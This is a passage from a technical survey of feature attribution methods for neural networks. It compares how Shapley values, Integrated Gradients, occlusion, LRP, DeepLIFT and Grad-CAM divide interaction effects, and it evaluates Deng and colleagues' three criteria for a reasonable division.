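The conditional version seems the worst of the three references for judging how methods divide interactions, because it would require them to divide an effect of −1 in a model that only adds. The baseline and marginal versions don't have this problem, but both can run a network on inputs unlike its training data, and some of the resulting interactions may reflect how the network behaves on those inputs. Deng and colleagues use a fixed baseline in their comparison of fourteen methods.

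### Words, tokens and other groupings

Language models often split words into pieces called tokens, so "raining" may become "rain" and "-ing". An analyst can score the tokens separately or treat the word as one feature. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) uses this example to show that the word's score need not equal the sum of its tokens' scores.

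Treating "raining" as one feature leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it excludes masked inputs that keep only one of the word's two tokens. The word's single-feature effect is then the sum of the dividends for "rain", "-ing" and the pair. Its interaction with "cats" is the sum of the dividends for "rain" with "cats", "-ing" with "cats", and all three tokens. The three-way interaction therefore becomes part of a pair effect, and dividends with opposite signs can cancel.

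Merging also changes the shares. Suppose the three tokens have an interaction effect of 6 and no other effects. The Shapley value gives each token 2, so "rain" and "-ing" get 4 together. If "raining" is one feature, it splits the 6 equally with the third token and gets 3. In general, if an interaction involves k tokens inside the word and m outside it, the tokens inside get k/(k + m) of the effect in total, while the merged word gets 1/(1 + m). These shares differ only if k is at least 2 and m is at least 1.

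*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) similarly explains the difference between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores by higher-order interactions with features outside the group. *groupShapley* (2021) treats scoring the group and summing its members' scores as separate methods that agree only under certain conditions.

Zheng and colleagues propose a third score. It uses only interactions that contain every token of the word, and takes from each the share that those tokens would get under the Shapley value. The table shows how the three scores treat a single effect of 6:

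| Tokens with the effect | Sum of the tokens' Shapley values | Shapley value of the merged word | Score of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| rain, -ing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| rain, cats | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| rain, -ing, cats | 4 | 3 | 4 |

They prove that the gap between their score and the tokens' total comes entirely from effects that involve some but not all of the word's tokens. This result doesn't extend to the Shapley value. In the last row, the effect involves the whole word, and merging the tokens still changes the Shapley value from 4 to 3.

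Their score also leaves out the effect each token has on its own. For g, the two features together score 2, although they produce the whole output of 5. The score is better understood as a measure of how much the features act as a unit than of their total contribution.

That measure can help an analyst choose a grouping. Zheng and colleagues compute the fraction of the effects on a group's members that comes from interactions containing the whole group. They trained small networks on formulas with known interactions, and the fraction averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. In BERT-large, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the fraction was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half. The difference is in the expected direction, though these are only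 two phrases.

Grouping also matters in tabular data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that merging categories of race lowered race's average SHAP value and shifted importance to other features. Each version of the data had its own newly trained classifier, so some of the shift may have come from the models. An auditor who looked only at the scores could still conclude that race mattered less.

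### How many interactions are large

If one split described trained networks much more simply than the alternatives, that might be a reason to prefer it. Ten features can form 1,023 possible groups, so a split in which only a few dozen groups matter would simplify the description considerably.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with ordinary dividends in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. They chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences as features and ran three language models on every masked version. On average, between 29 and 51 groups per sentence had an effect at least 5% as large as the largest one.

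Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested a wider range of models: four image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a network that classifies 3D shapes. They used nine or ten features per input, such as image patches, phrases or parts of a motorbike. The average number of large, or "salient", interactions per sample ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is an exact match).

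However, the method makes sparsity easier to find. Zhang and colleagues use AND and OR effects together. For ten features, this gives about 2,000 adjustable numbers to match 1,024 outputs, so the outputs can be split between AND and OR effects in many ways. Their algorithm picks the split with the smallest total of absolute effects, which favours sparse solutions. It also allows errors of up to 2% of the average gap between the full and baseline outputs. The finding that 100 numbers can replace 1,024 is still informative, but it doesn't show that the ordinary dividends are sparse.

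The counts also cover only a few selected features. For the image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's output into 25 blocks and masked only the ten most active, so the counts are weak evidence about interactions among thousands of pixels.

### Conditions for sparsity

Both papers also give mathematical conditions under which few interactions should be large. Ren and colleagues assume that groups above a certain size have no effect, that the average output rises as more features are present, and that it doesn't fall too steeply as features are masked. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the average output rises with the number of features present and that the gain from one more feature changes only gradually.

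These conditions limit averages, and an average can be small when large effects cancel. Ten features form 45 pairs. If 22 pairs had effects of +1 and 22 had −1, the effects would add up to almost nothing, even though 44 of them were large. Zhang and colleagues account for this with a cancellation factor η between 0 and 1, which is near zero when effects of the same order mostly cancel. Their upper limit on the number of large interactions is M/(η·ε), where ε is the threshold for a large effect and M is the smallest total that could produce the observed averages.

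η was measured rather than derived. It was above 0.1 for about 97% of samples from language models and 87% of samples from image classifiers, so heavy cancellation seems to be uncommon. The explanation for sparsity is therefore partly theoretical and partly experimental.

The condition that the average output rises held for 85% to 90% of the sentences Ren and colleagues tested. The other sentences had somewhat more large interactions but still few, 43 to 80 on average, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a sentence to have few large interactions.

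Training also affects which interactions a network uses. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that well-trained networks relied mainly on single features and small groups of features. When the networks began to overfit, the new interactions were mostly among medium-sized groups.

### Whether sparsity favours one reference

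Sparsity gives some support to the baseline and marginal splits, which describe the model alone. Both give a linear model no interactions, while the conditional split can give it some when features are correlated. If the aim is to describe the model, the sparser split is also more accurate in this case.

However, sparsity is not a valid criterion for choosing the baseline. For g, the baseline (0, 0) gives two nonzero effects and (0, 1) gives one, but only because (0, 1) leaves x2 switched on. Using the input itself as the baseline gives the sparsest result, but every effect is then zero and the attribution explains nothing.

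The split also depends on the kind of effect. Ren and colleagues describe a network that recognises sky if at least one of several patches is blue. With ten patches, all 1,023 dividends are +1 or −1, while a single OR effect captures the same behaviour. They list other cases in which dividends are not sparse, including random noise in the output and tasks that depend on whether a count is odd or even. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR effects are not the only way to represent what a network computes.

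The same interactions recur across inputs, which is better evidence for their split. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, the 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the large interactions in an average photograph. Nine facial parts give about 1,000 candidates, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10%. An arbitrary split would be unlikely to produce interactions that recur this often, but a different split might do as well or better, and they did not test one.

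Sparsity therefore helps more with computing a split than with justifying it. SPEX, an algorithm that searches for large interactions in long inputs, relies on sparsity to avoid running the model on every masked version of an input.

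## How fourteen methods divide the same effects among features

Once an analyst has chosen the baseline and the features, an attribution method only has to divide the resulting effects. Deng and colleagues write fourteen methods in this way. In each of them, the attribution of feature i is a weighted sum,

a_i = Σ_S w(i, S) · H(S),

where S runs over all nonempty groups of features. H(S) is a single-feature effect if S has one member and an interaction effect otherwise, and w(i, S) is the share of that effect that goes to feature i. On this view, a method is a list of weights.

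The formula is informative only when the weights follow a rule that can be stated in advance. If the weights could change freely from one model and input to the next, any list of numbers would fit the formula, as long as at least one effect was nonzero.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes one family of such rules, the Harsanyi set. These rules divide each group's effect only among the features in that group, using non-negative weights that add up to 1, so they all satisfy completeness. With a baseline of (0, 0), the model g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1²·x2 at (1, 1) has an effect of 3 for x1 alone, 0 for x2 alone and 2 for their interaction. The family allows any split from (3, 2) to (5, 0).

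Many of the fourteen methods fall outside the Harsanyi set. Some have weights that add up to more than 1, and others treat different parts of one interaction effect differently. To cover the second group, Deng and colleagues also give a finer form, a_i = Σ_κ w(i, κ) · I(κ), which assigns a weight to each term I(κ) of the Taylor series at the baseline, where κ lists the power of each feature in the term.

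### Occlusion

Occlusion-1 sets one feature to its baseline value and records the drop in the output:

a_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at baseline).

Masking feature i removes the effect of every group that contains i and leaves all other effects unchanged. The score therefore drops by the sum of the removed effects, so each member of a group receives the group's full effect. For g, the attributions are 5 and 2. In the study-room network, whose score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, so the attributions sum to 9 although the score is 5.

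Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses a single coalition, with all other features present. Using only this coalition can also make scores too small. The network that detects a desk or a lamp has an effect of 1 for each object and −1 for their interaction. With both objects present, Occlusion-1 gives each of them 1 − 1 = 0, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

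Occlusion-patch divides an image into patches, masks each one, and gives every pixel in it the full drop in output. A pixel therefore gets the effect of every group that overlaps its patch, including groups that don't contain the pixel. If g had a third feature that never affected the output but shared a patch with x1, both features would score 5. The drop is a reasonable score for the whole patch treated as one feature, but not for each pixel in it.

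Prediction Difference replaces the feature with sampled values instead of one fixed value and averages the drops. For each sampled value, the weights are the same as in Occlusion-1, but the sampling can matter more than the weights. Suppose that in the data for g both features are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. Drawing replacements from all cases gives x1 a score of 2.5 and x2 a score of 1. But the method often draws only from cases that match the input on the other features. Because x1 and x2 are always equal in this data, every replacement then equals the original value and both features score 0.

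### Equal division

With N as the set of all n features, the Shapley value's average over all orders of adding the features is

a_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! · [f(x_{S ∪ {i}}) − f(x_S)].

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Deng and colleagues derive the weights from this formula with a combinatorial identity, but a shorter argument also works. As features are switched on one by one, a group's effect enters the output when its last member is switched on. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/|S| of the effect on average. For g, switching on x1 first adds 3, and x2 then adds 2. In the other order, x2 adds 0 and x1 adds 5. The averages are 4 for x1 and 1 for x2.

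The argument uses only outputs on masked inputs, so it holds for any model, including one without derivatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Harsanyi observed this equal split in 1963. They also cite a later theorem that the Shapley value is the only linear method that splits pure interactions equally.

Deep SHAP is a back-propagation method. It starts with an attribution for the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's attribution among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their Shapley values. Deng and colleagues prove that the weights are 1/|S| for one such step, where a single unit is treated as the output and the units in the layer below as the features.

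The result for one step doesn't extend to a whole network. Suppose a network computes x1·x2·x3 by multiplying x1 and x2 first and then multiplying the product by x3. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x3 and 1/2 to the intermediate product, which leaves 1/4 each for x1 and x2. A network that multiplied x2 and x3 first would compute the same function, but Deep SHAP would give 1/2 to x1 instead of x3.

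### Division by degree

Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients as an integral along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

a_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt.

With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives feature i a share κ_i/K of a single term I(κ), where K = κ1 + ... + κn is the term's total degree. Differentiating the term with respect to x_i brings down a factor of κ_i. At a fraction t of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, the derivative times x_i equals κ_i · t^(K−1) · I(κ). The integral of t^(K−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/K, so feature i receives (κ_i/K) · I(κ).

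In g, the term 3·x1 goes entirely to x1. The term 2·x1²·x2 has a total degree of 3, so x1 gets two thirds of it and x2 gets one third. The attributions are 3 + 4/3 = 4.33 for x1 and 0.67 for x2. Integrating the partial derivatives at (t, t), which are 3 + 4t² and 2t², from t = 0 to 1 gives the same values.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the usual argument for the degree rule, which is that a feature should get credit in proportion to how many times the model multiplies by it. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example x1¹⁰⁰·x2, x1 gets 100/101 of the output instead of the half it would get under equal division. Raising x1 by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% multiplies it by only 1.01. The rule therefore makes sense for someone who cares about proportional changes, but someone who cares about removal has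 no reason to prefer it, because masking either feature brings the output to zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets three conditions on analytic models:

- It is linear.
- It divides every product of powers by degree.
- It is continuous: as a model's Taylor polynomials include more terms, their attributions approach the model's attribution.

The first two conditions determine the attributions for every polynomial, because a polynomial is a sum of products of powers. Continuity then extends the attributions to the whole model. As in their other results, this relies on the Taylor series at the baseline converging throughout the input range.

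The theorem reduces a question about networks to one about how to divide products of powers among features, but it doesn't determine that division. A method that divides each product equally can also be linear and continuous, and the same argument then leads to the Shapley value.

The degree rule also depends on how a feature is measured. Suppose x1 is the side length of a square plot of land, and the data are changed to use its area, u = x1². The same model becomes 3·√u + 2·u·x2. Both features now have power 1 in the interaction term, so the Integrated Gradients attributions change from 4.33 and 0.67 to 4 and 1. The Shapley values are 4 and 1 in both versions.

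The interaction effects don't always determine the Integrated Gradients attributions. The function x1²·x2 − x1·x2² is 0 on all four masked inputs at (1, 1), so every effect is zero. Integrated Gradients still gives 1/3 to x1 and −1/3 to x2, which no weighting of zero effects can produce. Deng and colleagues define a group's weight by dividing by its total effect, which is zero here, so only their finer form works.

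They also suggest that Integrated Gradients may be biased toward bright pixels and that the Shapley value may suit image classification better. Integrated Gradients' weights don't depend on brightness, and it splits a term such as x1·x2 equally whatever the pixel values. But brighter pixels can increase the size of the terms that give them a larger share. In (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), x1 gets 55 of the joint 90 because the joint term with the higher power of x1 is larger.

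Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, often drawn from the training data. If the baseline for g is (0, 0) half of the time and (1, 1) the other half, the attributions are 2.17 and 0.33, because a baseline equal to the input gives attributions of zero. The average effects are the same as in the marginal version of functional ANOVA (1.5, 0 and 1), and the method splits the interaction effect of 1 between the features by degree.

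DeepLIFT Rescale is a back-propagation method that divides a unit's attribution among its inputs in proportion to how much each one changed the unit's weighted sum. Input i changes the sum by its weight times (x_i − x_i′). For a single unit, this gives the same result as Integrated Gradients. For example, (x1 + x2)³ can be treated as a single unit with a cubic activation. At (5, 1), the inputs contribute 5 and 1 to the sum, so both methods split the output of 216 into 180 and 36.

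DeepLIFT Rescale and Integrated Gradients can differ when a network has two layers. Suppose the first layer squares x1 and the second squares the sum, giving (x1² + x2)². At (1, 1), the second layer receives two inputs of 1, so DeepLIFT Rescale gives each of them half of the output of 4. Integrated Gradients gives 2.33 to x1 and 1.67 to x2. DeepLIFT Rescale agrees here with the Shapley value because the first layer has already applied the exponent on x1, so the exponent doesn't affect how the second layer's output is split. Sarpong and Commey claim a match between DeepLIFT Rescale and Integrated Gradients only for small changes in the input, in networks made up of linear layers and monotonic activations.

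### First-order methods

Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input, a_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. For g at (1, 1), the gradient is 3 + 4 = 7 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so the attributions are also 7 and 2. They add up to 9, although the output is 5.

Deng and colleagues conclude that Gradient×Input keeps only a first-order term for each feature and leaves out all interactions. However, their proof expands the model at the input, while their proofs for Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value expand it at the baseline. The first-order terms of g at the baseline are 3 and 0, but Gradient×Input returns different values. Sarpong and Commey call Gradient×Input the first-order term around the origin, which would also give 3 and 0.

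Neither paper rewrites Gradient×Input in terms of effects measured from a baseline of zero, but the derivation takes one line. Differentiating a term I(κ) with respect to x_i and multiplying by x_i gives κ_i · I(κ), so adding up all the terms gives

a_i = Σ_κ κ_i · I(κ).

This holds whenever the Taylor series at zero converges in a region around the input. Gradient×Input therefore includes interactions, and it counts them repeatedly. In g, x1 gets 3 plus twice the interaction effect, and x2 gets the interaction effect once. The method counts the effect three times in total because the interaction term has degree three. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, it gives x1 a hundred times the output.

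Repeated counting doesn't always make scores too large, because terms with opposite signs can cancel. The function 1 − e^(−x) is almost exactly 1 at x = 10, but its gradient there is so small that Gradient×Input gives about 0.0005, a problem known as saturation.

Gradient×Input gives feature i κ_i times each term, while Integrated Gradients gives it κ_i/K times the term, where K is the term's total degree. If every term has the same total degree, Gradient×Input is exactly K times Integrated Gradients. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), K is 3, so Gradient×Input gives 540 and 108, and Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.

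A similar result holds for some models with no Taylor series at zero. A model is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by a positive number c always multiplies the output by c^k. The gradient at c·x is then c^(k−1) times the gradient at x, and the Gradient×Input attributions sum to k times the output. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) states both facts as a lemma.

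*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses homogeneity to reduce the computation that Integrated Gradients needs. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added inside each unit), the degree of homogeneity k is 1, so a single gradient multiplied by the input gives the same attributions as the integral from a zero baseline. For positive inputs, one such network computes min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), both single-feature effects are 0 and the interaction effect is 1. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients both assign that 1 entirely to x1. A method that left out interactions would give both features 0.

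LRP-ε, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a unit's attribution among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. It adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In ReLU networks it matches Gradient×Input, apart from the effect of ε. Sarpong and Commey state this only for networks without biases, but the formula in Deng and colleagues includes the bias in the denominator, so the match holds with biases too. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), both methods give 1 and 1. The output is 1 and comes entirely from the interaction, so each feature gets the full interaction effect.

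Grad-CAM explains image classifiers using the outputs of a late convolutional layer. These outputs consist of many channels, each a small map of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, and adds the results at each location. It then sets negative scores to zero. Deng and colleagues analyse the scores before that last step and describe them as first-order terms of a linear stand-in for the network.

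Grad-CAM's features are activations, so any interaction between pixels that the earlier layers compute is inside a single feature. If the rest of the network only averages each channel and adds the averages with fixed weights, the linear description is exact. Otherwise, Grad-CAM applies Gradient×Input to the channel averages and, like Gradient×Input, counts interactions repeatedly, in this case between channels.

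The description of Occlusion-1 also depends on the expansion point. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, expanded the model at the input and listed Occlusion-1 among the methods without interactions. The 2023 version lists it as giving every interaction in full to each member. Both descriptions are correct. Measured from the input, the effects of g are the OR effects of 5, 2 and −2, and Occlusion-1 reports the 5 and the 2 but drops the −2. Measured from the baseline, the effects are 3, 0 and 2, and Occlusion-1 counts the 2 twice. A table of weights can only compare methods fairly if every row uses the same expansion point.

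### Separating positive and negative inputs

Three back-propagation methods treat a unit's positive and negative inputs separately. The reason, according to Deng and colleagues' 2021 version, is that positive and negative influences can cancel during back-propagation and produce a misleading explanation.

A unit that computes ReLU(z1 + z2) illustrates the three rules. Suppose its two inputs, multiplied by their weights, are z1 = 4 and z2 = −1, so the output is 3. Measured from a baseline of zero, the single-feature effects are 4 for z1 and 0 for z2, because the ReLU outputs 0 when z2 is the only nonzero term. The interaction effect is the remaining −1.

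LRP-αβ divides α times the unit's attribution among the positive inputs and β times the attribution among the negative ones. To preserve the total, α and β must add up to 1. Papers that write β as a positive number and subtract it state this condition as α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive input gets 6 and the negative input gets −3. Deep Taylor is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0, which gives them 3 and 0.

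DeepLIFT RevealCancel measures what the positive inputs contribute as a group by averaging their effect with the negative inputs off and with them on, which here gives (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The same calculation for the negative group gives (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. These are the Shapley values with each group as one player, so each group gets half of the interaction effect. DeepLIFT Rescale gives 4 and −1 for the same unit, assigning the whole interaction effect to the negative input.

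With more inputs, all three methods divide a positive group's share of an interaction by degree among its members, and LRP-αβ and RevealCancel do the same for the negative group. Deng and colleagues also find that LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor give some inputs a share of effects they had no part in. For example, if the unit has an added bias of 5, the ReLU stays on throughout, so the effects are 4 and −1, with no interaction. The output still changes by 3, from 5 to 8. If Deep Taylor divides that change, it again gives 3 and 0, so the positive input's share includes the −1 that belongs to the other input alone. RevealCancel gives 4 and −1.

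The table shows the weights for all fourteen methods, measured from the baseline. An interaction term has s features and total degree K, and K⁺ and K⁻ are the total degrees of its positive and negative inputs. An asterisk marks rules that Deng and colleagues derive for a single layer.

| Method | Share of an interaction term for feature i | Result for g |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | 5, 2 |
| Occlusion-patch | 1, also for other pixels in the same patch | 5, 5 (if both share a patch) |
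| Prediction Difference | 1, averaged over replacement values | depends on sampling |
| Shapley value | 1/s | 4, 1 |
| Deep SHAP* | 1/s | depends on the network |
| Integrated Gradients | κ_i/K | 4.33, 0.67 |
| Expected Gradients | κ_i/K, averaged over baselines | depends on sampling |
| DeepLIFT Rescale* | κ_i/K | depends on the network |
| Gradient×Input | κ_i | 7, 2 |
| LRP-ε | same as Gradient×Input in ReLU networks | depends on the network |
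| Grad-CAM | κ_i, with channel averages as features | depends on the network |
| LRP-αβ* | α·κ_i/K⁺ or β·κ_i/K⁻, plus shares of effects that involve only inputs of the opposite sign | depends on the network |
| Deep Taylor* | as LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 | depends on the network |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel* | κ_i/K⁺ or κ_i/K⁻, halved if the term mixes signs | depends on the network |

Most of these methods assign each single-feature effect in full to its own feature. The exceptions are LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, which multiply these effects by α or β, and the first-order methods, which multiply each term by its degree. Occlusion-patch also gives each pixel the single-feature effects of its neighbours.

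### Checking the formulas on trained models

Deng and colleagues tested seven of the fourteen formulas by computing attributions from the effects and comparing them with the methods' actual outputs. They used polynomials of degree two and three-layer networks with sigmoid units, both trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They measured the error as the length of the difference between the two attribution vectors, divided by the length of the actual vector.

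For the polynomials, the errors were zero, except for 0.12% for Integrated Gradients and 0.16% for Expected Gradients, which came from approximating the integrals. For the sigmoid networks, the errors were:

- 0 for Gradient×Input,
- 0.82% for Integrated Gradients and 0.90% for Expected Gradients,
- 1.18% for the Shapley value,
- 2.36% for Occlusion-patch with 2-by-2 patches, 2.46% for Occlusion-1 and 2.69% for Prediction Difference.

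These errors are small, but the test was quite easy. The polynomials have no terms above degree two, so the formulas have to match exactly. The zero error for Gradient×Input is also automatic, because the derived expression for that method is its definition.

For the sigmoid networks, Deng and colleagues computed only the terms of degree one and two, because there are too many terms to compute them all. They also created each baseline by adding random noise to the input, so the baselines were probably close to the inputs, where a second-order approximation works well for almost any smooth function. For example, for the function e^(x1 + x2) with a baseline of (0, 0), attributions from the first two degrees differ from the true Shapley values by 0.6% at an input of (0.1, 0.1) and by 37% at (1, 1). The reported errors are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the approximation is with an all-black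 baseline, which is far from most images.

Stopping at degree two also removes the main difference between the rules. The only interaction terms of degree two are products of two features, such as x1·x2. Equal division and division by degree both split these in half, so the formulas tested for the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients were identical for any given baseline. The experiment could not have shown whether a method divides x1²·x2 two to one, or how any method divides an effect among three features.

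Deng and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or the six back-propagation methods in the experiment. They left out the back-propagation methods because the formulas for these methods mainly describe a single layer. The examples with x1·x2·x3 and (x1² + x2)² show that the one-layer weights for Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT Rescale can be wrong after only two layers.

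## Three criteria for a reasonable division and which methods pass

Some differences between the fourteen division rules look like errors, and others like matters of choice. Occlusion-1 counts the joint effect of 2 in the model g twice. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients count it once and differ only in how they divide it. Deng and colleagues propose three criteria for judging whether a method divides effects reasonably.

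### The criteria and the reasons for them

The criteria apply to the terms of the Taylor series at the baseline. A term I(κ) belongs to the group of features that appear in it, and w(j, κ) is the share of the term that a method gives to feature j.

- Low approximation error: the terms that a method uses should account for almost all of the output. If it uses terms up to degree K, then f(x) = f(x′) + Σ I(κ) + ε_K, and the remainder ε_K should be negligible.
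- No outside allocation: w(j, κ) = 0 for every feature j outside the term's group.
- Complete allocation: the shares w(j, κ) of each term add up to 1.

The study-room network, whose score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, illustrates the reasons. A method that used only first-degree terms would explain the 3 and miss the 2. The book produces the 3 even when the desk and lamp are absent, so they should get none of it. The 2 appears only when all three objects are present, so those three should share it, and a chair in the same picture should get nothing. The three shares should add up to 2, because a larger total would overstate the effect.

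A method that meets all three criteria also satisfies completeness, apart from the small remainder, but a method can satisfy completeness without meeting the criteria. For a unit with effects of 4 and −1 and no interaction, Deep Taylor gives scores of 3 and 0. These scores satisfy completeness because they have the right total, but they don't meet the criteria, which require every feature's attribution to equal its own effect when the model has no interactions.

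### The verdicts

Deng and colleagues reach these verdicts:

| Methods | Low approximation error | No outside allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | pass | pass | pass |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass |
| Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference | pass | pass | fail |
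| Occlusion-patch | pass | fail | fail |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | pass | fail | pass |

Gradient×Input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM fail because, in this analysis, they give no weight to any term above the first degree. Occlusion-1 and Prediction Difference give every member of a group a weight of 1, so they count the effect of a three-feature group three times. Occlusion-patch does the same and also gives a weight of 1 to pixels outside the group that share a patch with a member.

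LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor give positive inputs a share of effects that involve only negative inputs, and LRP-αβ also does the reverse. Both pass complete allocation because α and β add up to 1, but only when a unit has inputs of both signs. For example, if α = 2 and β = −1, and a ReLU unit has two positive inputs of 4 and 1, LRP-αβ gives them 8 and 2, although the output is 5.

Deng and colleagues add that passing does not make a method ideal, since the criteria are only one perspective among many.

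### How firm the verdicts are

If complete allocation is applied literally, the three first-order methods should also fail it, because the shares of a term that no feature receives add up to 0 instead of 1. The table makes sense only if complete allocation covers just the terms that a method uses.

Which criterion Gradient×Input fails depends on the expansion point. Deng and colleagues expand at the input, where its scores of 7 and 2 for g leave out terms that add up to −4, so it fails on approximation error. In an expansion at the baseline, the same scores count the joint effect three times, so it passes that criterion and fails complete allocation. The scores add up to 4 more than the output either way, so the method deserves to fail, but the table lists a different fault than it would if every row used the baseline.

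The first criterion also has no threshold, and the error depends on the model as much as on the method. Gradient×Input has no error on a linear model with no constant term. In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) found that a second-degree expansion missed an average of 8.4% of the output change for a small fully connected network with sigmoid units and 42% for a small convolutional one.

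That paper was the first version of the framework. It covered seven methods, and its third criterion was an unbiased baseline. The 2021 version kept this criterion and extended the analysis to fourteen methods. The 2023 version dropped it and split the old second criterion, correct assignment, into no outside allocation and complete allocation. The table shows how many of the three criteria selected methods met in each version:

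| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion-1 | part of 1 | part of 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | not covered | 3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | not covered | 3 | 3 |

In 2021, Deng and colleagues gave Grad-CAM a perfect score. Grad-CAM explains only the last layers of an image classifier, and they argued that a first-order expansion describes those layers well. In 2023, they failed the same method because it uses only first-order terms.

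In the earlier versions, a baseline was unbiased if all features differed from it by similar amounts. White pixels differ a lot from an all-black baseline and black pixels don't differ at all, so a method using that baseline can highlight a dog's white fur and ignore its black fur. Shifting every pixel by the same amount would remove the bias, but Deng and colleagues note that this usually has little effect on the output. They preferred to average over baselines made by adding a little random noise to the input, as Expected Gradients can do. But a slightly noisy picture of a dog still shows the dog, so these baselines hardly represent the absence of features.

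The 2021 verdicts on this criterion are also inconsistent. The Shapley value passed and Integrated Gradients failed, although the paper describes the Shapley value as usually setting absent features to zero. A black pixel then gets a Shapley value of zero, because including it doesn't change the input. Dropping the criterion was reasonable, since an analyst can use the same baseline with every method, but the problem with black pixels remains.

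### Same scores, different verdicts

Whether a method meets a criterion sometimes depends on how a paper formulates the method. In 2020, Deng and colleagues noted that LRP-ε and Gradient×Input are equivalent, yet LRP-ε met one criterion and Gradient×Input met none.

Whether DeepLIFT Rescale breaks the rule against outside allocation depends on which formula is used to describe it. Take a single unit that computes (x1 + x2)², with an input of (2, 1) and a baseline of zero. The single-feature effects are 4 and 1, the interaction effect is 4, and DeepLIFT Rescale gives x1 a score of 6 and x2 a score of 3. In the 2020 formula, the 6 is two thirds of every higher-degree term, including the effect that belongs to x2 alone, which breaks the rule. In the 2023 formula, the 6 is x1's own effect of 4 plus half of the interaction, which is allowed. Both formulas give the correct scores.

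A more robust test would be to check whether any shares that meet the criteria can reproduce a method's scores. DeepLIFT Rescale passes this test here. Deep Taylor fails it on the unit with effects of 4 and −1, because the criteria allow only 4 and −1 as the scores.

### From one layer to a whole network

The verdicts on Deep SHAP, both DeepLIFT rules, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor come from derivations for a single layer. A single-layer counterexample is enough to show that a method fails a criterion, but a method that passes for one layer may still fail in deeper networks.

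For example, suppose a network computes x1·x2·x3 twice, once by multiplying x1 and x2 first and once by multiplying x2 and x3 first. It then subtracts the second result from the first and adds x1. The two products always cancel, so the output is x1. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP splits the first product into 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the second into 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The final attributions are 3/4, 0 and 1/4. They add up to the output of 1, but x3 gets a quarter of the credit even though the output depends only on x1. DeepLIFT Rescale gives the same result if the network multiplies with squaring units, because it also splits a product of two numbers equally.

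The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients pass more clearly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that every model splits into pure interactions, each of which depends only on the features in its group. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, and both give zero to features that never affect the output. Any method that satisfies completeness allocates each pure interaction in full, and the zero rule keeps the allocation within the group. If the method is also linear, its attributions for the whole model are the sums of these allocations.

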